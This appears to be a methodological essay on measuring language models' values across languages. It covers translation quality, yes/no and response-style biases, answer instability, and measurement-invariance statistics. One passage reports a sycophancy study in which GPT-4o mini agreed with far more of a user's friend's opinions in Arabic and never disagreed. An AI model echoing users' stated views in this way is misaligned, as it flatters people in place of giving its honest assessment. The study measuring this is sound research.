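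The 72 wordings in Weeber's study included a negation and an opposite of each statement, and both orders of the answer options. A model that tends to agree more in German would agree with both a statement and its negation, so the two answers would cancel out. The Political Compass studies had no such safeguard, so some of the differences they found between languages may reflect answering habits. However, Weeber's team recorded only agreement or disagreement, which hides a change from "agree" to "strongly agree", and they had excluded the models most sensitive to wording. Their regression also used Mixtral as its reference model. In the usual coding, the language coefficients then describe Mixtral, and separate terms show how the effect of language differs in other models. Some of those terms were significant.

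A second experiment by Weeber and colleagues is less exposed to translation problems. They trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, once to prefer left-wing answers and once to prefer right-wing ones, and then repeated the test in all five languages. The answers moved in the intended direction by similar amounts in every language. The translated statements were the same before and after training, so any fault in them has little effect on the measured change. This is strong evidence that these models carry political positions across languages, but it doesn't show that the positions were identical across languages before training. Levy Yeyati and colleagues add that even if one round of training affects all languages alike, a company's whole training process may not.

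### How researchers check translations

All of these comparisons depend on the quality of the translated items. Researchers mainly check this by having people rate the translation, scoring it with software, or translating it back into the original language. The checks in model studies are usually much less thorough than the European Social Survey's TRAPD procedure.

Human checks often cover only part of the material. Weeber's study uses statements from Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Beyond prompt brittleness*, translated the statements into English with DeepL and had native speakers check a sample of 20. Such a sample gives an idea of how common errors are, but any errors in the unchecked statements remain. If one statement in twenty were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include none of the wrong ones 36% of the time.

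*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a dictionary of moral vocabulary in several languages to measure which values appear in a model's reasoning. To build it, the researchers machine-translated the English word stems, translated them back, and asked native speakers to verify only the ambiguous or low-confidence translations. This saves effort, but a translation system can assign high confidence to a word with the wrong connotation, such as the Spanish word for loyalty, one of the five values the dictionary covers. Translation errors in the dictionary can also distort how researchers read a model's answers, even when the question was sound.

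Automatic scores take little enough effort to compute that they can cover every item. Some count the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and others come from a neural network that predicts how a person would rate the translation. They are useful for comparing translation systems over thousands of sentences but less suited to a questionnaire, where a single wrong word can change the question. A translation that turned "wealthy" into "healthy" could share every other word with the reference and score well.

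Helwe and colleagues instead used back-translation to test whether each model could handle a language at all. They had the model translate an English text into the language and back, and excluded the language if the result no longer resembled the original. This didn't check the questionnaire, which they translated with Google Translate. In Thai, the models that passed chose "strongly disagree" for every statement. The researchers suggest that inaccurate translation may be to blame, but a political position calculated from such answers is meaningless whatever the cause.

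*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) examined English texts labelled with moral themes such as care, fairness and authority, which a language model translated into Polish. It found that the translations preserved the moral content. The paper also cites earlier findings that machine translation generally preserves meaning but distorts tone and style, and can bias measures of emotion.

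That is reassuring for research on which values a text appeals to, but questionnaires need more exact translation. If a translator turns "people should work" into "people must work", software that sorts texts by moral theme would put both versions in the same category, because both are about duty. But somebody could easily accept the first and reject the second. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting moral judgments in each language from the start, though they then have to find another way to make the questions comparable.

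### Languages with little training text

Translation problems are likely to be worse in languages with little training text. Translation systems have fewer examples to learn from, and researchers may struggle to find qualified people to check the results. The model that answers the questionnaire was also trained on less text in the language, so it may misinterpret even a correct translation. Testing a second translation can't reveal this problem, because the same model would answer both versions.

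Several studies found signs of weaker comprehension. The models that Helwe and colleagues tested completed the questionnaire for at least 48 of 50 nationalities when prompted in English, but completed it in only 14 to 28 of the 33 languages. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Aya-Expanse-32B, a model built for multilingual use, gave unusable answers about 35 times as often in Persian as in English. They suggest that such gaps may come from differences in the amount of training data, which the developers have not disclosed.

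Weak comprehension is easy to mistake for a cultural difference, because the languages that models understand least well are often spoken in societies that differ a good deal from English-speaking ones. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They used a language model to translate the prompts into Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and had bilingual speakers check the translations. The answers matched the surveys slightly less well in the local language than in English, by 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the models understood the culture less well in these languages or understood the languages themselves less well.

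Weeber and colleagues expect that a model with little training text in a language will tend to behave in that language as it does in English, because it has little else to draw on. If they are right, real differences in stance from English should be smaller in such languages, and a large measured difference should make us suspect an error. Gurgurov's team found that in larger models, answers in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian often did not shift to the libertarian left as answers in the other languages did, and some were nearer the centre. This could reflect more moderate or conservative text in those languages. We would also expect it if the model could only partly interpret the statements, because answers unrelated to the content tend to cancel out and leave a score near the middle.

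Presenting a model with both a statement and its opposite can help separate these explanations. A model that understands a statement and rejects it should usually accept the opposite, whereas a model that doesn't understand it will often accept or reject both. But a model with a strong tendency to agree will also accept both, even if it understands them perfectly.

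## Answering habits and random variation

Someone who answers "yes" to "Do you not agree?" may mean that they agree or that they don't. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative, so the speaker doesn't agree. German and French have words, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative question. So even if a question is perfectly translated, "yes" may not mean the same thing in two languages. A researcher who counts every "yes" as agreement may report a difference in values that doesn't exist.

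In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested how often this happens with language models. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The questions concerned up to 105 short moral stories, such as one in which a character named Finn does something that may be wrong.

### Reading the word or the sentence

In one part of the experiment, the models had to write a sentence that began with "yes" or "no", and the researchers interpreted each reply in two ways. First, they applied a fixed rule that "yes" affirms the term in the question, so "yes" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" counted as "wrong". Second, they had another language model classify what the whole sentence asserted. Native speakers of four of the languages checked 400 of these classifications and agreed with 95.5% of them. Both methods used the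 same replies, so a bad translation couldn't explain a disagreement between them.

For each model and language, the researchers correlated the stories' scores under the two readings. The median correlation was 0.99 after plain questions but only 0.67 after negative ones. The sentences themselves had hardly changed. Their scores correlated at 0.94 with those of sentences the models wrote without having to begin with "yes" or "no".

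The two readings of a single reply conflicted in 3.3% of cases after plain questions and 31.3% after negative ones. Three judge models re-examined a sample of these conflicts with more reasoning. They upheld the reading of the sentence in 93% to 96% of the sampled conflicts after negative questions but only about half of those after plain questions, so errors by the original judge account for part of the 3.3%.

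The table shows how often "yes" affirmed the term in the question and "no" rejected it, averaged over the eight models. The English questions represent similar constructions in the other languages, except that Japanese had no counterpart to the second question.

| Question | English | Chinese | German | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% | 96% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 97% |
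| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% | 21% | 58% | – | 41% | 91% |
| "Do you not oppose it?" | 22% | 47% | 59% | 42% | 42% | 78% |

In English, "yes" to "Wasn't it wrong?" almost always meant that the act was wrong, but in Chinese it usually meant that the act was not wrong. Counting "yes" answers would therefore make it look as if the models often held opposite moral views in the two languages. A separate rule for each language wouldn't solve the problem, because the meaning of "yes" also changed between English constructions. It is safer to read the whole sentence, or to have the model choose between letters that each stand for a complete statement.

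### Asking both "wrong?" and "right?"

A model may also favour the word "no" whatever the question is about. To measure this, Huang and colleagues asked about each story in two opposite wordings. Let *q*ₚ be the share of clear replies that judge an act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and *q*ₙₚ the share that judge it wrong when the question is "Was it right?" Then

*s* = (*q*ₚ + *q*ₙₚ) / 2

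*b* = (*q*ₚ − *q*ₙₚ) / 2.

The first quantity, *s*, is the model's judgment, and *b* is the effect of the wording. A preference for "no" lowers *q*ₚ and raises *q*ₙₚ, so it makes *b* negative but largely cancels out in *s*. Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Language | *q*ₚ ("Was it wrong?") | *q*ₙₚ ("Was it right?") | *s* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
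| German | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

The model's judgment is the same in both languages, but it answers "no" more often in German. A researcher who asked only "Was it wrong?" would therefore find the model 15 percentage points more lenient in German, while one who asked only "Was it right?" would find it 15 points stricter.

In the experiment, *b* was negative for all 48 combinations of model and language when the questions were plain. It averaged −0.11, so the two wordings gave results 22 points apart on average. More than half of the variation in *b* was specific to particular combinations of model and language, so researchers can't correct for it with one figure per model or one per language. When the models chose between lettered statements, they tended to prefer the second one and the one that repeated the question's own term. Reversing the order of the statements balances out the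 first preference but not the second.

The formulas don't separate judgment from habit perfectly. A model may answer "no" to both questions because the act is neither right nor wrong, and its *b* will then be negative even if it has no habit of answering "no".

A model can also seem unbiased on one test for answering habits and show a bias on another. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), an earlier study of moral dilemmas in English, measured such biases on a scale from −1 to 1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the answer word and −0.21 from the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08, but it strongly favored the affirmative answer, at +0.42, when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no".

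### Response styles in people and models

Survey researchers call people's answering habits "response styles". The main ones are acquiescence (agreeing regardless of content), extreme responding (choosing the ends of the scale) and midpoint responding (choosing the middle). The most consistent cultural pattern in Baumgartner and Weijters's review is that people in more individualistic cultures agree less readily, choose the midpoint less often and tend to choose the ends more.

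People also choose the midpoint more and the ends less when they answer in English as a second language than when they answer in their native language. The wording of the scale can have a similar effect. "Strongly agree" could become *fortement d'accord* in French, which is literal but sounds unfamiliar, or *tout à fait d'accord*, which is stronger but idiomatic. Respondents choose unfamiliar labels less often, and familiarity matters more than an exact match in strength. The literal translation could therefore make French speakers seem more moderate than they are.

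Measuring acquiescence requires items worded in opposite directions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) averages the answers to both kinds of item before reversing any scores, so a respondent who agrees with everything ends up above the midpoint. It measures extreme responding by the share of answers at the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding by the share in the middle. Those shares are harder to interpret, because a person with strong views will also choose the ends.

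Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this reasoning to 56 models. They used a personality questionnaire that includes both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agreed more with items of the first kind agreed less with items of the second, whereas models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

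The bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so they did not share a habit of agreeing. The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, not values, and compared models, not languages.

The evidence that one model has different answering habits in different languages is less clear. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In English, they leaned towards "no", and four of the five did so even when "no" meant that they agreed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, but the questions in those languages came from different collections and involved different tasks, so language may not explain the difference. Huang and colleagues used the same stories in every language and found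 a preference for "no" in German too.

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, compared three models from 2024 in six languages. They told each model that a friend held some opinion on climate change, abortion, feminism or atheism, and asked for the model's own stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 63 of the 353 opinions in English and disagreed with 39. In Arabic, it agreed with 160 and disagreed with none. Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on 328 opinions in English but only 184 in Arabic.

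GPT-4o mini never disagreed in Arabic, even though the opinions included views for and against each cause, which suggests a general tendency not to disagree in that language. However, the researchers did not pair each opinion with its opposite, so they could not separate this tendency from a change of stance. Translation errors may also have contributed, since GPT-4o translated the prompts. Neither study shows that models copy the response styles of a language's speakers.

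A habit of choosing the middle of the scale can also make a model seem closer to some groups of people than to others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found signs of this habit in Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral model. To check for this effect, it compares people's answers with those of an imaginary model that always picks the exact midpoint. This model has no views, so any difference in how close it seems to each group comes from how people use the scale. A real model's closeness to a group is informative only if it goes beyond this baseline.

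### Polyglots and multitudes

Labat and colleagues tested two hypotheses about multilingual models. A model could be a "polyglot" that gives the same answer whatever the language of the question, or a "multitude" whose answers depend on the language, as if it contained several monolingual models with different values. They used 24 items from the European Values Study, which professional survey teams had translated into all eight languages of the experiment.

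They gave each item to a model in 5,760 versions, combining the eight languages with all 120 orders of the five options, three prompt endings and two label types (letters or numbers). They took the most probable label as the answer, so sampling added no random variation. Because every order appeared equally often in every language, a preference for the last option, for instance, could not systematically favour one answer.

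Of more than thirty models, seven were consistent enough for closer study. Even the most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer to an item in only 59% of the versions on average. The figure rises to 77% if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as the same answer, and "disagree" and "strongly disagree" do too.

The researchers then asked how much of this variation was due to language. They used mutual information, which measures how much easier it becomes to guess the model's answer once we know the language of the question. If *R* is the answer and *L* the language,

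*I*(*R*; *L*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *L*).

Here *H*(*R*) is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how uncertain we are about them:

*H*(*R*) = −Σ *p*(*r*) log₂ *p*(*r*),

where *p*(*r*) is the share of versions that receive answer *r*. *H*(*R* | *L*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, when we know the language. Suppose a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four. Without knowing the language, we face an even choice between two answers, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the language removes it entirely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the model instead agreed in half of the versions in every language, its answers would be just as mixed overall, but the mutual information would be 0.

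Averaged over the 24 items, language provided between 0.19 and 0.35 bits of information about the answer, depending on the model, and option order between 0.21 and 0.26. In four of the seven models, order provided more. But a factor with 120 values can seem informative by accident, because only 48 answers remain for each order. Labat and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalised figure for each factor *X*:

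2 × *I*(*R*; *X*) / [*H*(*R*) + *H*(*X*)].

On this measure, language scored higher than order in all seven models, with 0.08 to 0.15 against 0.05 to 0.06. The normalisation is crude, since it lowers the figure for order simply because there are many orders, even if none of the information is due to chance. For four of the models, the conclusion that language matters more than order therefore depends on the normalisation.

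The differences between items were much larger. The next table gives the mutual information between language and answer, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject of the item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Needing a job to develop one's talents | 0.56 |
| A duty to care for ill parents | 0.43 |
| Putting work before spare time | 0.39 |
| A duty to society to have children | 0.38 |
| Work as a duty towards society | 0.25 |
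| Homosexual couples as parents | 0.15 |
| Taxes to prevent pollution | 0.14 |
| Preferring men over women in hiring | 0.12 |

When asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B's most common answer was to agree in two languages, to be neutral in three and to disagree in three. When asked whether men should be preferred in hiring, all seven models most often disagreed in each of the eight languages. The same model can therefore resemble a multitude on work, with answers that vary by language, and a polyglot on sex discrimination, with the same answer in every language. Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harm may have made their answers uniform on discrimination but not on work or family duty.

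Mutual information measures any effect of language. A mistranslated item would raise it, and so would a model's preference for a particular word, such as the German for "disagree". The researchers did not test rewordings of the items, so they can't exclude either explanation. All seven models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Are the answers too unstable to express values?

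Some researchers doubt that answers to questionnaires reveal a model's values at all. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave two models ten versions of the Political Compass test that differed only in phrases such as "your opinion" and "your view". The changes in wording moved each model's result by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some phrasings and disagreed with them under others. Four of the ten models in the study never picked an option when the prompt did not require one, which makes it doubtful that their forced answers reflected a position.

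Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, extended the objection to cultural values. They gave five models 180 survey questions, sometimes reversing the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers to the same questions.

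In another experiment, they asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. With four options and no neutral one, the model favoured some nationalities over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. They interpret this as a sign that the model values all lives equally and that the forced choice produced the ranking. The neutral answers could also come from a habit of choosing the midpoint. The experiment shows that changing the format can create or remove a ranking, but not which format better reflects the model's stance.

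One reply to the objection is that many of these changes are small. *The Generation Gap* (2024) asked models 249 World Values Survey questions using eight prompts. Answers to 56.3% of the questions were inconsistent, but for 95.5% of them, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its immediate neighbours. Both of Röttger's models also always stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the Political Compass. This helps a researcher who only wants to know a model's general leaning, but is less useful for comparing languages, since the differences between languages may be just as small.

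Models' judgments become much more stable when researchers balance out the answering habits. Huang had models rate each course of action in 24 formats that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The resulting estimates of stance typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas the biases in yes/no answers reached 0.9. The estimates also agreed well with decisions that the models explained in free text, with a median correlation of 0.87.

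Huang and colleagues found similar stability across languages. They took each model's scores in each language, subtracted what all the models had in common in that language, and looked for the closest match among the other 47 combinations of model and language. In 39 of 48 cases, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. If the answers were only noise, a model would not be recognisable across languages. With free sentences, the number fell to 15, perhaps because the sentences gave less graded scores.

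The objection therefore succeeds against studies that rely on a single format, but it doesn't show that models have no measurable stance. Khan and colleagues similarly concede that stability may hold in specific circumstances and that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

### How large a difference between languages must be

Chance is the simplest source of false differences between languages. Suppose a model agrees with an item 60% of the time in both English and German. If researchers ask once in each language, the two answers will differ 48% of the time. Even with 100 answers per language, the shares who agree will differ by about 14 percentage points or more one time in twenty. Repeated sampling reduces this error, but it doesn't remove a model's preference for answering "no" or choosing the last option, which will recur in every sample. It also can't make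 up for a lack of items. Huang collected 1.35 million replies, but the main analysis uses only 18 dilemmas.

Researchers need to vary the question format to account for answering habits. Reversing the order of the answer options doesn't change an item's meaning, so its content can't justify a change in the answer. If the reversal moves a model's score by 0.8 points, a 0.5-point gap between English and German measured in only one format could also come from the format. A difference between languages is therefore evidence of a different stance only if it exceeds the variation caused by trivial format changes.

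We can make the rule more precise. A habit that affects both languages equally cancels out when we subtract one score from the other, however strong it is. Only a habit that differs between the languages distorts the comparison. Researchers should therefore try every format in both languages and check whether the gap between them stays the same, as in this invented example with a five-point scale:

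| Model and format | English | German | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, usual order | 3.2 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Model A, reversed order | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Model B, usual order | 3.2 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| Model B, reversed order | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

Both models' English scores change by 0.8 when the options are reversed. Model A's gap between languages hardly changes, so the format is a poor explanation for it. Model B's gap changes sign, so its average of −0.3 is not very informative. A study that varied the format only in English would have to use the full 0.8 as its threshold, and would therefore dismiss Model A's gap as well.

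At least two formats are needed, and the choice of formats matters. Reversing the order of the options can reveal a preference for a position, but detecting a preference for "no" requires opposite wordings of the item. A gap between languages that remains after all of these changes can still be a translation artefact.

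## Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

To find the translation artefacts that changes of format leave undetected, psychometricians examine the pattern of people's answers across several items. They test it against measurement invariance, which we can write as an equation. Let *y* be a person's answer to an item, η (eta) the person's level of the construct and *g* the language group. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, give the condition as

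*F*(*y* | η, *g*) = *F*(*y* | η),

where *F* is the probability distribution of the answers. Once we know how strongly a person holds a value, learning which language they answered in should not change our prediction of their answer. The condition does not require German and English speakers to have the same values.

### The factor model

Since nobody can observe η, researchers need a model that links it to the answers. For item *i* in language group *g*, the usual one is

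*y*ᵢ = τᵢ₍g₎ + λᵢ₍g₎ × η + ε,

or, in words, answer = intercept + loading × construct + error.

The construct, η, is a person's position on whatever the questionnaire measures, such as work ethic. It has no natural unit or zero point, so researchers choose them, often by setting the average in one group to 0.

The intercept, τ (tau), is the answer we expect from someone whose η is 0. "Work is useful" would have a higher intercept than "Work should always come first", because people with an average work ethic agree with it more readily. If *Pflicht* sounds sterner than "duty", the German item will have a lower intercept than the English one.

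The loading, λ (lambda), is how many points the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit. It is high for an item closely related to the construct and near zero for an item that people with strong and weak work ethics answer alike. The error, ε, covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a lapse of attention.

Respondents must choose from a fixed set of options on a scale, so many researchers add thresholds to the model. They assume that each answer reflects a continuous leaning, and they estimate the points along it where the answer changes from one option to the next. A scale with five options has four thresholds. If a translator turns "agree strongly" into "agree totally", the last threshold moves up in that language, and fewer people with the same leaning will choose the top option.

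### What each level of invariance permits

The intercepts and loadings have the subscript *g* because they may differ between languages. Levels of invariance differ in how much of the model must be the same in every group.

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | The structure of the construct, but no scores |
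| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences and relationships within each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores between groups |

Even configural invariance can fail. Meuleman, Davidov and Seddig (2018), in *Comparative Survey Analysis*, introduce Wiebke Breustedt's study of trust in political institutions, such as parliament and the police, in 32 democracies. Breustedt found the same structure in only 19 of them, and only after dropping the item about the civil service, while full invariance held in three.

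*Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) explains metric invariance by comparing the Celsius and Kelvin scales. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, but a reading of 300 is a different temperature on each. So if loadings are equal across countries but intercepts are not, researchers can test whether the gap between men and women is larger in Germany than in Britain, but not whether Germans score higher than Britons. Under the same conditions, they could compare how far a persona moves a language model's answers in German and in English, but not the answers themselves.

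Comparing the answers themselves requires scalar invariance. Wu and colleagues argue that the spread of the errors must also be equal, a condition called strict invariance, but most researchers accept a weaker standard.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a questionnaire has four items with answers from 1 to 5. All the loadings are 1, and the average construct level is 0 in both languages, so there is no difference in values. Every intercept is 3, except that the wording of item 4 lowers its intercept by 0.8 in language B. The expected answers are then simply the intercepts:

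| Item | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Scale mean | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The scale mean falls by 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 points although nobody's values differ. The same fault would lower the mean by only 0.05 points in a sixteen-item questionnaire, and by the full 0.8 in a single-item study. Metric invariance still holds, because a person one unit higher on the construct scores one point higher in either language. Comparisons within a language therefore remain sound.

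Now suppose all the intercepts are 3, but item 4 has a loading of 0.5 in language B instead of 1, perhaps because the translator replaced a precise word with a vague one. The scale mean is 3 + η in language A and 3 + 0.875η in language B, because the loadings in language B (1, 1, 1 and 0.5) average 0.875.

| Construct level | Language A | Language B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.000 | 2.125 | +0.125 |
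| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
| +1 | 4.000 | 3.875 | −0.125 |

The error now depends on the person's work ethic. Scores in language B are too high for people with a weak work ethic and too low for people with a strong one, so adding a constant to every score can't correct them. The error also distorts differences measured within a language. Moving from −1 to +1 on the construct raises the score by 2 points in language A but by only 1.75 in language B. A researcher who asked a language model to answer first as an easygoing employee and then as a strict one could wrongly conclude that the persona mattered less in language B.

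### Testing invariance

Researchers estimate the loadings and intercepts from the answers of many people. The standard method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify beforehand which items belong to which construct and fit the factor model to all the groups at once. They first let each group have its own loadings and intercepts, then constrain the loadings to be equal across groups, and finally constrain the intercepts as well. Each constraint makes the model less flexible, so its fit to the data can only stay the same or get worse. If the fit hardly gets worse, it is plausible that the constrained parameters are equal across groups.

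Researchers traditionally judge the loss of fit with a chi-squared test. The test statistic is a measure of misfit multiplied by one less than the number of respondents, so in a large survey even a trivial difference between groups becomes statistically significant. Researchers therefore also use indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the complexity of the model, and its best value is 0.

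A common rule is to accept a constraint if the CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire, applies these cut-offs but notes that there is no consensus on them.

The choice of rule can reverse the result. Wu and colleagues compared scores on a 1999 mathematics test between seven countries, which form 21 pairs. When they forced the loadings to be equal, 19 pairs passed by the change in CFI, but the chi-squared test would have rejected 19. Only seven pairs passed the CFI rule for equal intercepts, all between culturally similar countries. Every pair that combined an East Asian country with Australia, New Zealand, Canada or the United States failed on either loadings or intercepts.

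Testing only the loadings would have missed most of these problems, yet this was normal practice for a long time. Wu and colleagues cite a 2000 review in which 99% of studies tested loadings but only 12% tested intercepts.

The cut-offs have several weaknesses. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) recommends a limit of 0.002 for the change in CFI, so a questionnaire whose CFI falls by 0.005 would fail this rule but pass another published one. In the simulations in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007), the loss of fit was smaller when the groups differed in size, so a fault could be easier to miss when comparing a large English sample with a small Hausa one. Most of the simulations behind the popular cut-offs also used only two groups, while international surveys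 often cover dozens.

Chen also found that when all the faulty items shift in the same direction, the loss of fit does not grow steadily with their number. In the four-item example, if the wording lowered all four intercepts by 0.8 in language B, a model with equal intercepts would still fit perfectly, because it would estimate the average construct level in language B as −0.8. The questionnaire would pass the test, and the researcher would report the shift as a difference in values. A mistranslated answer option can have this effect because every item uses it. Passing the test is therefore good evidence against a fault in one or two items but weak evidence against a fault shared by all of them.

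### Partial invariance and alignment

A failed invariance test does not always rule out a comparison, though researchers dispute how much a failure matters. In the first worked example, a researcher could assume partial invariance by letting item 4 have its own intercept in each language and keeping the other intercepts equal. The three sound items would then determine the difference in the construct, and the spurious gap of 0.2 would disappear. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used mood ratings from Minnesota and China to show that researchers can still compare groups when some items function differently.

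The usual advice is to have at least two items with equal intercepts for each construct, and Davidov and De Beuckelaer used the same condition for Schwartz's values. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites a simulation in which comparisons stayed unbiased even when 80% of the items were faulty. But this helps only if the researcher frees the right items. Pokropek and Pokropek (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications*, complain that researchers have tools to repair comparisons but don't know where to apply them.

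Searching for the faulty items by hand becomes impractical with many groups. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs, and each item needs checking in all of them. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, describe an automatic alternative, the alignment method. It begins with separate loadings and intercepts for each group. A computer then searches for the group averages and spreads of the construct that leave the smallest total difference between the groups' loadings and intercepts. Each remaining difference *x* adds a penalty of

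*f*(*x*) = (*x*² + 0.0001)^¼.

This penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so one large difference is penalized less than several moderate ones. In the first worked example, the item averages in language B differ from those in language A by 0, 0, 0 and −0.8. The penalties for three possible explanations, leaving out the loadings because they are equal, are as follows.

| Assumed difference in the construct | Differences left in items 1 to 4 | Total penalty |
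|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, −0.8 | 1.19 |
| −0.2 | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −0.6 | 2.12 |
| −0.8 | +0.8, +0.8, +0.8, 0 | 2.78 |

The method correctly selects a difference of 0 and flags item 4. But if the wording had instead lowered items 1 to 3 by 0.8 and left item 4 unchanged, the penalty would be smallest at a construct difference of −0.8, and the method would flag item 4, the only sound item. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge this risk when most items share the same fault. A translator who consistently prefers stern words could produce such a pattern.

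As a rough guide, they trust the results if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts (or thresholds) differ. In their own analysis of a civic knowledge test that 14 countries had used in two surveys, 22% differed. Alignment can also allow comparisons that fail the stricter tests. Meuleman and colleagues report that, in Vera Lomazzi's study of attitudes to gender roles in 59 countries, it allowed valid comparisons across more countries than the classical test did.

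### Testing one item at a time

Researchers can also test whether people with the same level of the construct answer a single item differently in two languages. Such a difference is called differential item functioning. To compare people with the same level, researchers usually match respondents by their total score on the questionnaire.

Ordinal regression does this for items with several ordered options. For each step *k* of the answer scale,

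log [*P*(*y* ≥ *k*) / *P*(*y* < *k*)] = αₖ + β₁*S* + β₂*G* + β₃(*S* × *G*).

Here *S* is the total score, *G* is 0 for English and 1 for German, and αₖ is the constant for step *k*. Pokropek and Pokropek give the version for items with two options, which has a single constant.

The researcher first fits the equation with *S* alone, then adds *G*, and then adds the product of the two, checking each time whether the prediction improves significantly. If only β₂ matters, the item shows uniform differential functioning, meaning it is harder or easier to agree with in German at every level of the construct. With β₂ = −0.69, for example, the odds of reaching any given step are half as high in German as in English among people with the same score. This corresponds to a lower intercept in the factor model. If β₃ matters, the differential functioning is non-uniform, meaning the gap changes with the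 level of the construct, as it does when a loading differs.

A statistically significant result may still be too small to matter. *Invariance and item bias of the Mental Health Continuum Short-Form* flagged three items when it compared South African students by language group, but judged the practical effect negligible because language explained so little of the variation in the answers.

Pokropek and Pokropek tried such methods on a known translation mistake. To measure political participation, the 2014 European Social Survey asked people whether they had worked in "another organisation or association". The Slovenian version said "another political organisation or association", so people who had helped at a sports club should have said no. Using 400 respondents per country, they tested the item once among four countries and once among ten.

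A regression that compared the countries in pairs flagged the mistranslated Slovenian item both times. Alignment flagged no items, which fits the paper's simulations, where it raised few false alarms but missed many real faults. In the four-country test, the regression also flagged the same item in Hungary, although the paper mentions no translation error there, and its output did not distinguish the two cases.

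### Some items must be assumed fair

Matching people by their total score can make unbiased items look biased, because the total includes the item under suspicion. In the first worked example, item 4 lowers everyone's scale mean by 0.2 in language B. A person in language B who has the same mean as a person in language A must therefore be 0.2 higher on the construct, if we ignore random error. In a comparison of the two, items 1 to 3 seem 0.2 points too easy in language B, and item 4 seems only 0.6 points too hard. With enough respondents, the analysis will flag all four items.

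Researchers can remove the worst item, recalculate the totals and test again. This works well if only a few items are faulty, but a total made up mostly of suspect items is a poor standard for judging any of them. *The equivalence of measures on the Connectedness to Nature Scale* tested a translated questionnaire in two groups and found that 7 of its 13 items functioned differently.

The data can't show which items are fair. The averages of 3, 3, 3 and 2.2 in language B have at least two explanations. People may have the same values as in language A and face one item that is 0.8 points too hard. Or they may be 0.8 points lower on the construct and face three items that are 0.8 points too easy. Both explanations predict the same answers. We prefer the first because it involves one fault instead of three, but that preference relies on a judgement about how translations usually go wrong.

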